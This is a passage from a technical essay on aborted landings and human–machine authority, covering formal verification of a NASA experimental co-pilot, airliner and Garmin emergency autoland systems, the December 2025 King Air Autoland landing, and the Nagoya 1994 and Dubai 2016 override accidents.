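Whenever the error goes over the limit, the co-pilot eventually marks the sensor as unreliable. A similar property for the abort would be that whenever the pilot chooses a new landing site, the co-pilot eventually acts on the choice.

"Eventually" is a weak guarantee for an aircraft near the ground, because the property holds whether the response takes two steps or 2,000. Another published example includes a counter with a limit of five. A late go-around would also need a limit, preferably in seconds.

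The researchers ran 26 queries on the abort scenario, each taking between 44 and 140 steps. The 24 queries on the sensor scenario took between 6 and 67 steps, probably because the sensor fault comes earlier in the flight. The paper does not convert these model steps to seconds, so they do not show how quickly the co-pilot would offer a new landing site. Its example properties concern altitude, throttle, flight mode and sensors, but it does not specify which properties the abort queries covered.

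Without restrictions, nuXmv also found runs that made little physical sense, such as one in which the altitude stayed at zero with the throttle at its maximum. The researchers added a template of how the AW609 behaves, based on X-Plane data, to exclude such runs. Without the template, nuXmv also found a run in which the sensors developed an error but returned to normal before the co-pilot diagnosed it. This seems quite possible in reality, since GPS reception can recover as soon as an aircraft clears a tall building. If the template excludes such brief faults, the proofs do not cover them.

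### The nine errors

The combination of formal checks and simulation exposed nine errors:

| Where it was | Error |
|---|---|
| Co-pilot's rules | No response to the pilot's "agree" or "disagree" |
| Co-pilot's rules | No rule for a throttle of exactly 0.9, which let the throttle exceed 1.0 |
| Co-pilot's rules | No response to the pilot's selection after an abort |
| Co-pilot's rules | Abort flag never reset to "no" |
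| Co-pilot's rules | No check that a replacement sensor is reliable |
| Co-pilot's requirements | Misplaced parentheses in the formula for recommending a sensor |
| Expected pilot behaviour | Landing site chosen one time step too late |
| Translation to nuXmv | An internal Soar variable that did not belong in the model |
| Translation to nuXmv | Whole-number types for variables with fractional values |

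Three of these directly concern the abort. Because of the missing response, a pilot could call an abort, choose a new site and get no reaction from the co-pilot. With the abort flag still set, the co-pilot could keep acting as if an abort were in progress, perhaps even during the next approach. The late choice was an error in the pilot model, which selected a site one step after the options were ready. If the corrected model chooses immediately, it may suit the software better than it represents a real pilot, who needs time to read the options.

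Two of the five errors in the co-pilot's rules meant that it did not process an answer from the pilot. These are among the worst errors possible in this design, because the requirements always give the pilot the final say, but the pilot's answer would have had no effect on the machine.

Finding these errors may not have required formal methods. A test pilot who chose a landing site would soon notice that nothing happened. The throttle error makes a better case for model checking, because it depends on one exact value that a simulator run could easily miss. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not compare their results with what ordinary testing would have found.

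The translation errors show that a successful proof can be misleading. When the translator gave one variable the wrong type, nuXmv proved properties that should have failed, and the researchers noticed the problem during verification. A contradiction in a model can cause this, because a contradictory model has no possible runs, so any statement about all its runs is true. The paper gives the translator's algorithm but does not prove that the translated co-pilot always behaves like the original.

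### A gap between the two proofs

For the full argument to work, the two sets of proofs have to fit together. Let H be the expected behaviour of the pilot, R the co-pilot's requirements in AGREE, and P a property of the team. AGREE proves that

H ∧ R ⇒ P

while nuXmv proves that the translated co-pilot meets a set of requirements R′. The team property follows only if meeting R′ guarantees that the co-pilot also meets R.

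Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that the match is inexact. They developed the architectural model and the first version of the co-pilot at the same time, and the two ended up with different interfaces. For example, the AGREE requirements refer to a recommended sensor, a concept the Soar program lacks. AGREE and nuXmv also use different kinds of temporal logic, and referring to a variable's previous value is awkward in nuXmv. The researchers therefore checked the closest equivalent they could write for each requirement.

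The AGREE requirements allow a switch only to a reliable sensor, but the Soar co-pilot switched without checking the new sensor. If all three sensors disagreed, it could replace an unreliable GPS with an equally unreliable lidar. The proof of the GPS property depends on this check, so it does not apply to the co-pilot flown in the simulator. To fix this, the researchers proposed developing a systematic mapping between the two models.

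There is a larger gap around the abort. None of the paper's nine team properties mentions it, even though the model includes the abort command and the sensor that detects weight on the wheels. Two obvious properties to prove would be that the co-pilot never continues the landing if the pilot calls an abort before touchdown, and that it never changes the destination without the pilot's acceptance. All nine published properties could hold even if the pilot overlooked the damaged vehicle and landed on top of it.

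### When the pilot does not answer

The 2021 proofs assume that the pilot responds to every alert about a sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left for future work the cases where the pilot does not respond, for example because they are too busy. A pilot is likely to be that busy just after an abort, when they have to control the climb, watch for obstacles and perhaps talk to a controller.

Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, her summary of the finished project, reports that the team later analysed faults such as a delayed response. It used AMASE, an extension of AGREE that lets a component break its contract. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, give a result for a pilot who never answers. Two team properties fail. One is simply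 the requirement that the pilot responds. The other is the rule about how long the aircraft can keep using an unreliable sensor, and AMASE needed only two steps to break it:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | GPS | GPS |
| Is it reliable? | No | No |
| Was it reliable one step earlier? | Yes | No |
| Was a reliable sensor available one step earlier? | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |
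| Does the property hold? | Yes | No |

At step 0, the property allows the aircraft to use the GPS, which has only just become unreliable. By step 1, a replacement has been available and the pilot has not disagreed, but the co-pilot still has not switched. The CRM rule causes this problem by making the co-pilot wait for an acknowledgement.

Ganeriwala and colleagues therefore let the co-pilot switch sensors by itself if the pilot doesn't answer within 5 seconds and the error is within a set safety threshold. This is level 6 on Sheridan's scale, with 5 seconds for the pilot to veto the switch. They report that the co-pilot switched successfully in X-Plane without pilot input, but they don't say how many runs they did or report a new proof that includes the 5-second limit.

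The change applies only to the sensor scenario. A similar change to the abort scenario would need a safe default for when the pilot calls an abort but does not respond to the proposed landing site. The co-pilot could perhaps hold the aircraft at a safe height until the pilot answers or fuel runs low. Giving the pilot 5 seconds to veto an automatic abort would be harder to justify, because an airliner at 100 feet is only 8 seconds from the runway.

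The pilot in these models is also very simple, and either answers on time or, in the fault analysis, doesn't answer at all. A real pilot might agree without reading the message, press the wrong button or answer after the situation has changed. Researchers have built models of human thinking that could represent some of this behavior, but their main drawback, according to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), is that their complexity makes them harder to verify.

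### A co-pilot that learns when to warn

The project's co-pilot can also learn how early a pilot wants to hear about a sensor error. It receives a reward when the pilot accepts an alert, which makes it more likely to give that alert again, and a penalty when the pilot rejects one. It can learn only about intermediate errors, because it never warns about normal ones and always warns about the most serious.

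That restriction matters because a pilot may reject an alert that is usually false but still worth obeying, like the blocked-runway alert in the earlier example. A co-pilot that learned from such a pilot without limits would eventually stop giving the warning.

The "pilot" in these trials was a script with fixed answers, so the trials tested the learning method rather than anybody's real preferences. The description of the script is inconsistent. In a table, the script's answers call for a warning about a moderate GPS error but not about a larger one, whereas the text describes a pilot who wants warnings about all errors above a certain size.

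*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, NASA's review of the project by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, reports that the learned values settled after about 35 of 50 trials. However, they depended on the starting values, and the researchers had no firm rule for when to stop training. The co-pilot gave fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for different types of error and phases of flight. Separate preferences make sense for landing, because a position error that hardly matters in cruise could put the aircraft beside the pad.

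Davis reports that the team proved each of its requirements again for the learning version. The requirements fix what happens at both ends of the scale, so the co-pilot could meet them whatever it learned in between. The proofs therefore would not show that it had learned a sensible threshold.

### NASA's assessment in 2025

Neogi and colleagues reviewed AHMIIAS in May 2025, two years after it ended, alongside projects led by Penn State and MIT in the same NASA programme. Their review is not fully independent, because Natasha Neogi, who works at NASA, had advised on the 2021 case study and co-authored the follow-up involving the learning co-pilot.

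The researchers valued the framework mainly as a shared record of requirements, assumptions and models. Specialists from different fields could use it to see how changing the role of the pilot or the machine would affect the rest of the system, and to find conflicting assumptions before these caused problems in the safety assessment. The nine errors support this to some extent, as the researchers found the missing sensor check by comparing the architectural model with the co-pilot.

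However, in the slides for the same presentation, Neogi and colleagues (2025) warn against treating a single model as the only source of truth, because an error in it can then cause failures throughout the system. If the people writing a scenario forget a hazard, it will be missing from the requirements, the proofs and the simulation. Researchers on the Penn State project similarly concluded that safety analysis of a model cannot be trusted if the model leaves out a critical scenario.

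The review also questions how much designers can rely on the pilot. A safety assessment should count on a pilot's response only if the pilot has enough time, awareness and skill to make it. The AHMIIAS proofs assume the pilot's response without examining any of these conditions, and the published work includes no measurements of real pilots using the co-pilot. The most useful next experiment would have pilots fly the abort scenario while handling the climb and the radio, and record how often they answer the co-pilot, how long they take and whether they check the proposed site.

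However, Neogi and colleagues expect such aircraft to keep relying on people when something unforeseen happens. They cite an FAA and industry study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions contributed to 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist covered the malfunction. The AHMIIAS co-pilot can bring up a rerouting checklist because its designers anticipated a blocked landing pad. If a fault also prevented the aircraft from hovering, the pilot might have to reject all the sites on the list and find a runway.

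In *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, a longer NASA report from the same group, Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025) call for more research on how whole teams perform and on clear, timely communication between people and machines. Neogi and colleagues would introduce human–machine teams gradually, starting with work such as hurricane relief and fighting wildfires, where the benefits could justify risks that nobody has yet identified.

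## Systems that fly the landing themselves

The AHMIIAS co-pilot left both the landing and the decision to abandon it to the human pilot. Many airliners can already land themselves in fog while the crew supervise, and since 2020 some small aircraft have carried a system that can land after the only pilot has collapsed. On airliners, who can abandon an automatic landing depends on the aircraft's height and on what has gone wrong. During an emergency autoland, there may be nobody on board who can abandon the landing.

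### Landing an airliner in fog

Crews fly Category III approaches in thick fog, with a decision height below 100 feet instead of the usual 200, or with none at all. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022), part of the European certification standard for these approaches, distinguishes automatic landing systems by what happens after a fault.

| | Fail-passive system | Fail-operational system |
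|---|---|---|
| Typical equipment | One autopilot with monitors, or two that check each other | Two autopilots with monitors, or three that check each other |
| After one fault | Aircraft stays on its path, but the system does not complete the landing | The remaining equipment completes the landing |
| Pilot's task after the fault | Take control | Go around or continue, depending on height |
| Lowest decision height | 50 feet | Below 50 feet, or none |

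The number of autopilots matters because when two disagree, the system can detect a fault but can't identify which autopilot has it. With three, the system can exclude the one that disagrees with the others and still compare the remaining two. After that first fault, a fail-operational system works as a fail-passive one, so another fault would leave the landing to the pilot.

With a fail-passive system, the crew must see enough at decision height for the pilot to land by hand if the system then fails. A decision height below 50 feet has a different purpose. The aircraft is almost on the runway by then, and the pilot mainly checks that the visibility is good enough to take over the steering after touchdown.

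On approaches without a decision height, the crew don't have to see anything outside before touchdown. A crew who can't see the runway can't see a truck parked on it either. They then depend on controllers to keep the runway clear and to tell them promptly if the ILS transmitter develops a fault.

### Why the landing continues after a fault below alert height

A fail-operational system with a decision height below 50 feet, or with no decision height, must have an alert height of at least 100 feet and normally no more than 300. If part of the required backup equipment fails above alert height, the crew go around, unless they can switch to a higher decision height. If it fails below alert height, they ignore the fault and let the system land the aircraft.

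The main reason is that the remaining equipment only has to work for a short time. Suppose that each of two autopilots fails on average once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure), and that one fails just below alert height. The other has to work for perhaps 30 more seconds, including the first part of the landing roll. The chance that it fails in that time is

30 ÷ 3,600 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1 in 1.2 million

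Even if every such failure caused an accident, going around would be safer only if fewer than one in 1.2 million go-arounds ended in an accident. That seems unlikely in fog, close to the ground, with the same faulty equipment.

The calculation assumes that the two autopilots fail independently, but a fault in a shared power supply could disable both. *ALERT HEIGHT* (PEI_3721, 2020), a post on a pilots' forum, quotes an earlier version of the European standard that addressed this risk. That version required the chance of losing the whole landing system below alert height to be "Extremely Remote", and it required designers to take special precautions against backup systems disconnecting together.

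On some aircraft, a late fault is also less likely to prompt a go-around. *FCOM 4 APPROACH*, another forum post, quotes an Airbus manual's description of how the flight computers freeze the aircraft's landing category below 200 feet. A fault below that height downgrades the category only if both autopilots are off or the landing mode disengages.

Alert height is the closest thing an approach has to V1, the takeoff speed that separates stopping from continuing, because the right response to a fault changes there. But it applies only to faults in the landing system. The crew can still go around at 50 feet if a controller orders it, and EASA requires that the aircraft can do so safely from any point down to touchdown. When the decision height is below 50 feet, the aircraft must also have an automatic go-around that works until touchdown and stays engaged if the wheels touch the runway. Manufacturers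 typically fly about ten test go-arounds and run simulations to find out how much height the aircraft loses.

The standard also says that faults and poor performance in the landing system may cause go-arounds below 500 feet on no more than 5% of approaches. That is a generous limit, since US crews go around on roughly 0.4% of approaches for all reasons combined. The low-visibility landings must still be at least as safe, on average, as ordinary precision approaches with a decision height of 200 feet or more. EASA does not let manufacturers meet this target by arguing that such landings are rare.

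### Garmin Autoland

Airline autoland is designed for flights with two trained pilots who can take over, while Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed its emergency system for flights where no trained pilot can. The Air Current traces the idea to a Learjet that lost cabin pressure in 1999. Its two pilots did not respond to controllers for nearly four hours before the jet crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

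Regulators first certified Garmin Autoland in 2020. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026, up from just over 800 in mid-2024. They range from piston aircraft to business jets. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counts only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if the pilot seems unable to fly. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for British pilots and controllers, lists three automatic triggers:

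- **Inactivity.** On a King Air, a message appears if nobody has touched a Garmin control for 20 minutes, according to King Air Magazine (2023). It turns amber after another minute and red 30 seconds later, when the Autoland sequence begins.
- **Erratic flying.** The autopilot levels the aircraft, and Autoland starts if the pilot still does not respond.
- **Loss of cabin pressure.** An emergency descent mode takes the aircraft down, by default to 15,000 feet. Autoland follows unless the pilot intervenes.

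If Autoland activates automatically, the pilot has about 2 minutes to cancel before it takes control. If someone activates it with the button, it takes control within 10 seconds. The pilot can still cancel at any time after that by pressing the autopilot key or the red disconnect button on the control yoke.

Autoland then looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or closer if fuel is short. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for EASA, lists runway length and width, distance, terrain and weather among the selection factors. The airport must have a published satellite-navigation approach. Autoland is more likely to choose an airport with a control tower and unlikely to choose one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.

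Autoland lacks some of the information that a pilot would check. Older versions of the software can choose a closed runway, and any version may land against the flow of traffic. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* adds that the system receives no reports on how slippery the runway is. It also cannot detect other aircraft or follow a controller's instructions, so controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way. To give them time, Autoland broadcasts a mayday call and, unless there is high ground nearby, flies straight for 25 seconds before turning towards the airport.

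### Whether Autoland can abandon an approach

Autoland can change its plan on the way to the airport. Franklin writes that it selects a new destination if rain or snow at the first one exceeds its limit. If the aircraft arrives too high, it descends in a holding pattern before starting the final approach. According to the FAA, if the aircraft loses the GPS signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns.

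The Civil Aviation Authority states that Autoland will not go around if the runway is blocked, and The Air Current reports that the system has no go-around programmed. A controller who sees a vehicle on the runway cannot order it to go around. A passenger could cancel Autoland, but would then have to fly the aircraft.

The published descriptions leave some doubt about what the system would do in the last mile of the approach. Franklin writes that Autoland monitors known weather hazards until landing, but does not explain what would happen if heavy rain reached the runway when the aircraft was at 200 feet. The FAA does not distinguish between heights when it describes GPS loss, although flying straight ahead at 50 feet could be more dangerous than trying to land.

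Autoland also lands despite some equipment faults. According to Twin & Turbine (2019), it uses GPS to measure height if the radar altimeter fails, and lands without brakes if a brake servo fails. An airliner below alert height continues after a fault because its backup equipment still works, whereas Autoland may continue with degraded equipment because an unconscious pilot cannot take over.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out the go-around. Autoland has no sensor that detects vehicles, so a blocked runway would not trigger one. A go-around would also delay medical help for an unconscious pilot. Controllers usually have several minutes to clear the runway, because Autoland announces its destination, runway and estimated landing time. That notice does not help if a vehicle strays onto the runway in the last few seconds, or if the airport has no tower.

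### A lower standard for a worse emergency

Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight that loses its pilot is unlikely to end well. Garmin could therefore certify Autoland to a lower reliability standard than Category III systems, which need two or three sets of some equipment. Straub said that the airliner target of no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours would have kept the system out of many small aircraft. He would not say which requirements the regulators relaxed.

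Whether Autoland makes an emergency landing safer depends on who is on board, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose Autoland crashes once in 1,000 emergencies, an aircraft with an unconscious pilot and no Autoland crashes nine times in ten, and a healthy crew crashes once in 10,000. Per 1,000 emergencies, Autoland would reduce the expected number of crashes from 900 to 1 when the pilot is unconscious, but raise it from 0.1 to 1 when it lands in place of a healthy crew. To get back to 0.1, the crew would have to catch nine in ten of Autoland's fatal errors in time.

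The King Air's flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but the first real emergency in which Autoland landed an aircraft had a different cause.

### The King Air flight of 20 December 2025

A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, took off from Aspen, Colorado, at about 1:43 pm with two pilots and no passengers. At about 23,000 feet, it suddenly lost cabin pressure. According to a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, the pilots immediately put on oxygen masks, and the emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. The pilots decided to leave Autoland on and monitor it.

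Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. In a recording of the tower frequency, its synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The controller treated the King Air as if its radio had failed. He cleared it to land on any runway "if you can hear me" and closed the airport to other traffic. The aircraft flew a wide circle to the southeast, landed and stopped on the runway at about 2:20 pm.

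The pilots were conscious throughout, but Autoland has no message for conscious pilots, and its standard announcement of the destination always includes the words "pilot incapacitation". Another pilot in the area heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency. AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* describes a recording in which the crew found they could not change frequency, and a pilot who was listening told them they would have to cancel Autoland first.

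Both pilots got out without help. Fire officials said nobody needed medical treatment, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

### What the official record confirms

In a statement that AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes in full, the FAA confirmed that Autoland had activated and that the aircraft had landed with two people on board. It said that it was investigating and that the pilot had lost communication with controllers, but did not mention cabin pressure or whether the pilots were fit to fly. Neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, appears to have published findings by October 2026.

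The two accounts are compatible but leave the order of events unclear. The pilots may have lost contact before Autoland started, or Autoland may have caused the loss by locking the radio. The operator is also the only source for the reason for the activation. Some readers of aviation websites doubted that the cabin had lost pressure. The aircraft's next flight is weak evidence that it had, because the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City the following day at 11,000 feet, an altitude that does not require a pressurised cabin.

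"Automatically engaged" also needs qualifying, because the regulators describe Autoland as following an emergency descent only if the pilot does not intervene, normally after a 2-minute warning. Unless the King Air's settings were different, two alert pilots could have stopped Autoland before it took control. In that case, they would have chosen both to let it start and to let it land.

### Whether the pilots should have cancelled Autoland

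The operator defended the choice by citing cloud, mountains, ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the pilot in command's emergency authority. It also described Autoland as all-or-nothing, saying the pilots could not keep its navigation while using the radio normally.

The risk of oxygen deprivation is a better argument for leaving Autoland on than any of these. Lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement before the pilot notices, and a mask may not work properly. If the pilots had cancelled Autoland and then passed out, they would have depended on another automatic trigger to turn it back on, and the inactivity trigger on its own takes more than 21 minutes. Leaving Autoland on protected them against that, and they could still cancel it with one press.

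Critics replied that two healthy pilots in a flyable aircraft should have flown it. Several readers commenting on Niles's article, *Autoland Crew 'Consciously' Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)*, objected that the false report of incapacitation tied up controllers, emergency crews and a large area of airspace. Others thought the pilots might have wanted to see whether the system worked. Nothing published supports that suspicion, but the pilots had not given their account when these articles appeared.

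A reader of Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* complained that the aircraft spent about ten minutes at 18,000 feet crossing mountains, although lower ground to the west would have allowed a quicker descent. If his figures are right, Autoland kept the crew dependent on oxygen masks longer than necessary. But the western route would have required the pilots to plan a new descent through cloud and ice while dealing with the emergency.

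The legal position is less clear than either side suggests. The FAA told The Air Current that pilots may activate Autoland if they are partially incapacitated, but may not use it outside an emergency. Losing cabin pressure at 23,000 feet is an emergency, but the flight manual's limit refers to incapacitation. The operator therefore has to rely on the pilot's emergency authority, which covers only what the emergency required.

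Leaving Autoland on during the descent seems easy to defend. There was less reason to keep it on once the aircraft was low enough for the pilots to breathe without masks, because they could then have cancelled it, told the tower they were well and landed by hand. The case for leaving it on was stronger if the cloud and ice continued down to the airport or the pilots still felt unwell. Without the weather at the airport or an account from the pilots, it is hard to judge whether they should have taken over.

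The pilots' supervision mattered most on final approach, because only they could abandon it. If a vehicle had entered the runway, one of them would have had to disconnect Autoland, add power and climb away by hand. But The Air Current found no mention in the flight manual supplement that Autoland cannot go around. A pilot who did not know this could have lost several seconds waiting for Autoland to react.

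Garmin had put more thought into frightened passengers than into working pilots. It gave passengers a touchscreen for the radio partly to keep their hands away from the controls. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, defends this kind of full automation, arguing that it can prevent errors when people and machines interact. But the King Air had a crew, who had to work with a system designed for an empty cockpit. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event. Letting pilots use the radio normally and adding a message such as "pilots monitoring" would solve the communication problem without requiring a machine that can go around.

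If the FAA criticised the crew too harshly, other pilots might cancel Autoland when they need it. Pilots who used the whole-aircraft parachutes on Cirrus planes faced similar criticism for giving up a plane they might have landed. The manufacturer now credits those parachutes with saving 270 lives. Autoland's one success is encouraging but doesn't show that the system is reliable, because a system that failed on one landing in ten would also probably succeed the first time.

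### Aircraft without a pilot on board

Several developers want machines to fly routine landings with a supervisor on the ground. They cannot justify such a system by arguing that the alternative is an almost certain crash. The system must also handle a blocked runway, because over many thousands of flights it will eventually encounter one.

Merlin, an American company, is developing Merlin Pilot, a system to fly aircraft from takeoff to touchdown. New Zealand's civil aviation authority leads its certification, in coordination with the FAA. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the regulator has reviewed the tests of two components against their requirements. One is the flight-control computer, and the other interprets air traffic controllers' spoken instructions and replies to them. The review, completed in August 2026, is a step towards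 certification but does not approve the system for use.

The speech system could let a controller order a go-around directly, which Garmin's Autoland does not allow. Ryan says it can turn heading, altitude and speed instructions into commands for the flight-control computer, but does not say whether it can act on "go around". He also does not say who else could give that order or what the aircraft would do if it lost contact. Close to the runway, the system would have only seconds to recognise the instruction, check that it was meant for this aircraft and start climbing. A misheard call sign could make the wrong aircraft go around.

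Reliable Robotics, another American company, is developing an autopilot that stays engaged from taxiing to landing, initially for the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. A pilot on board will supervise it at first, but the company plans to move the pilot in command to the ground later. Brandon Suarez, one of its vice presidents, told The Air Current that this remote pilot would remain responsible and accountable for the flight. That pilot would presumably have the authority to order a go-around. Because the autopilot is for normal use, the company is designing it to meet or exceed the existing safety requirements for small aircraft and the standards for autoland.

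A remote pilot's authority is of little use if the radio link fails. Suarez's published comments do not cover what the aircraft would do then. One solution would be to borrow the idea of alert height, so that the aircraft goes around if the link fails above a set height and lands if it fails below. The go-around would give the link time to recover, but if it did not, the aircraft would eventually have to land unsupervised with less fuel. If the link failed below the set height, the aircraft would still need a way to detect a blocked runway by itself.

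Wisk, a Boeing company, plans an air taxi that carries passengers but no pilot, with a supervisor on the ground watching several aircraft. A supervisor who is dealing with one aircraft may not notice a problem on another's final approach, even if the communication link works perfectly. Wisk's aircraft would therefore need to recognise when to go around and do so without waiting for a command.

The US Navy's X-47B, an experimental jet with no cockpit, may have abandoned a landing because of a fault it detected itself. According to press reports from July 2013, it had landed twice on the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush when it detected a problem with a navigation computer during another approach and diverted to an airfield on land. The jet apparently found the fault while it still had enough height and fuel to go elsewhere, a situation in which an airliner's crew would also go around.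 But detecting a fault is only part of the decision, and a human operator may have ordered the diversion. The reported problem was in the navigation computer, so we also can't tell from this incident how the jet would have handled a lost link.

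## Override and transfer of control

In an override, one party, human or machine, cancels or replaces what the other is doing. The King Air pilots could have overridden Autoland by pressing one button. Two airline crews had much more difficulty getting their aircraft to do what they wanted. At Nagoya in 1994, a crew trying to land pushed against an autopilot that was trimming the aircraft to climb. At Dubai in 2016, a captain trying to climb away pressed a go-around switch that had no effect. Machines can also override pilots, and one system that does this on American fighter jets has saved about a dozen lives.

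### Nagoya: pushing against the autopilot

On the evening of 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with 271 people on board. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles. Thrust increased, and the aircraft rose above the glide path. The captain told him to disengage go-around mode and correct the descent, but the mode stayed on. The times below come from the official Japanese report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

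| Seconds after the lever | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Go-around mode starts at about 1,070 feet |
| 13 | Both autopilots come on, still in go-around mode |
| 31 | Stabiliser is close to its nose-up limit |
| 43 | Autopilots go off |
| 57 | Captain takes control at about 510 feet |
| 66 | Captain decides to go around, and the aircraft climbs steeply |
| 86 | Aircraft stalls at about 1,730 feet and the nose drops |
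| 100 | Aircraft hits the ground beside the runway |

The crash killed 264 people.

Two surfaces on the tail raise or lower an A300's nose. The control wheel moves the elevator, a hinged panel at the back. The stabiliser in front of it is about three times as large and normally moves to trim the aircraft, so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling. At Nagoya, the first officer used the elevator to push the nose down while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to bring it up, which Inagaki calls a conflict of intentions. The autopilot treated the first officer's push as a disturbance to cancel, much like a gust, so pushing only made it move the stabiliser further in the nose-up direction.

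In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the wheel would have disconnected the autopilot. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a review of the accident and its lessons, explains that landing and go-around modes were exceptions. In those modes, a pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevator, but no amount of force stopped the automatic trim. Airbus intended this as protection against a faulty autopilot, though the operating manual warned that overriding the autopilot could leave the aircraft dangerously out of trim.

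The first officer also tried the trim switch on his control wheel, which has no effect while the autopilot is on. Selecting landing mode would not have cancelled go-around mode, even though the crew wanted to land. They needed to disconnect the autopilot before the stabiliser had moved far, or turn the trim wheel by hand.

The crew also had few cues that the stabiliser was moving. Trimming with the switches makes a sound, but trimming by the autopilot does not. The cockpit was dark, and the position indicators were on the centre console, away from the pilots' forward view.

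When the autopilots disengaged, the stabiliser stayed where it was. The aircraft had slowed down, and an automatic protection called alpha floor increased thrust to prevent a stall. Because the A300's engines hang below its wings, the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over without knowing the stabiliser's position, and his go-around added more thrust. The nose reached about 53 degrees above the horizon before the aircraft stalled.

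### The fix that the airline postponed

Airbus already had a modification that might have prevented the accident at Nagoya. In June 1993 it offered airlines a change to the flight computers that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if the pilot pushed the control wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. The change worked only above 400 feet, and it would probably have worked at Nagoya. The autopilots there were on only between about 1,040 and 700 feet, and the investigators describe the resistance on the control wheel as strong, which suggests that the pilot was pushing hard enough to disconnect them.

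Airbus had developed the modification after similar incidents. At Helsinki in 1989, an A300 captain triggered the go-around levers by accident and pushed against the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up more than 35 degrees and slowed to 94 knots before he recovered by turning the trim wheel. At Moscow in 1991, an A310 crew who had been told to go around pushed the controls forward to limit the climb. The aircraft reached 88 degrees nose up and 30 knots, then went through repeated stalls and steep climbs before they regained control.

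Airbus recommended the change but did not require it, and China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair. After the crash, the French regulator ordered airlines to make the change within 24 months, and the FAA gave US operators 60 days. The US National Transportation Safety Board wanted the autopilot to disconnect at any height and in any mode. A height limit can be justified, because a pilot who bumped the wheel at 100 feet in fog could lose the automatic landing. But below the limit, where the crew has the least time to recover, the autopilot would also stay connected when a pilot moved the wheel deliberately.

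The Moscow incident shows that an autopilot that disconnects when pilots push against it has to do so before the trim moves far, and that the pilots have to notice. The crew's push disconnected the autopilot only after a change of mode. By then the stabiliser was at its nose-up limit, and the crew thought the autopilot was still on.

For this reason, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also asked for functions to prevent an extreme out-of-trim condition and a warning to alert pilots directly if one developed. It recommended better training too, but thought training could only partly prepare crews for rare situations under stress. The FAA later revised its regulation and guidance on autopilots, partly because of this accident.

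Pilots have also overridden automatic thrust by hand. In September 1993, the automatic system on an Air France Boeing 747 started a go-around during an approach to Tahiti. The pilot continued to land by holding all four thrust levers back, but he did not switch the system off. One lever slipped from his hand and moved to full forward thrust. With the other engines in reverse, the aircraft veered off the runway and ended up in a lagoon. Four people were slightly hurt.

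### Dubai: a switch that did nothing

On 3 August 2016, an Emirates Boeing 777 with 300 people on board was landing at Dubai in a shifting wind. The captain was flying by hand, and the autothrottle moved the thrust levers to idle below 25 feet, as designed. The aircraft then floated along the runway. The captain thought it would not land within the touchdown zone, so he decided to go around.

According to SKYbrary, pilots usually set go-around thrust by pressing a switch on the thrust levers. In the air, the autothrottle then moves the levers forward. The captain pressed the switch, announced "go-around" and raised the nose, but the levers stayed at idle.

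According to the United Arab Emirates' official report, the Air Accident Investigation Sector's *Runway Impact during Attempted Go-Around* (2020), the right wheels had touched the runway about four seconds earlier. Neither pilot realised that the aircraft had touched down, and after touchdown the go-around switches have no effect on the autothrottle. The contact lasted six seconds, but both sets of main wheels registered as on the ground at the same time for less than two.

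Boeing's crew manual did describe this behaviour. According to the passage quoted in AirlineRatings' *Emirates crash report suggests engine power came too late*, go-around mode stays active if the wheels touch during a go-around, but pilots cannot start an automatic go-around after touchdown. Pressing the switch a few seconds earlier could therefore have worked, even if the wheels had then touched the runway. Disabling the switches on the ground is presumably sensible, because a pilot who pressed one by accident while braking could get full thrust.

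The aircraft still climbed at first, because it had speed to spare. The first officer checked that it was climbing, and the crew selected gear up. He then read back a new altitude from the controller and set it. In the eight or so seconds after leaving the runway, the aircraft slowed from 153 to 131 knots and reached 85 feet. Ignoring drag and changes in wind, the loss of speed was enough for a climb of

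(78.7² − 67.4²) ÷ (2 × 9.81) ≈ 84 metres, or about 275 feet

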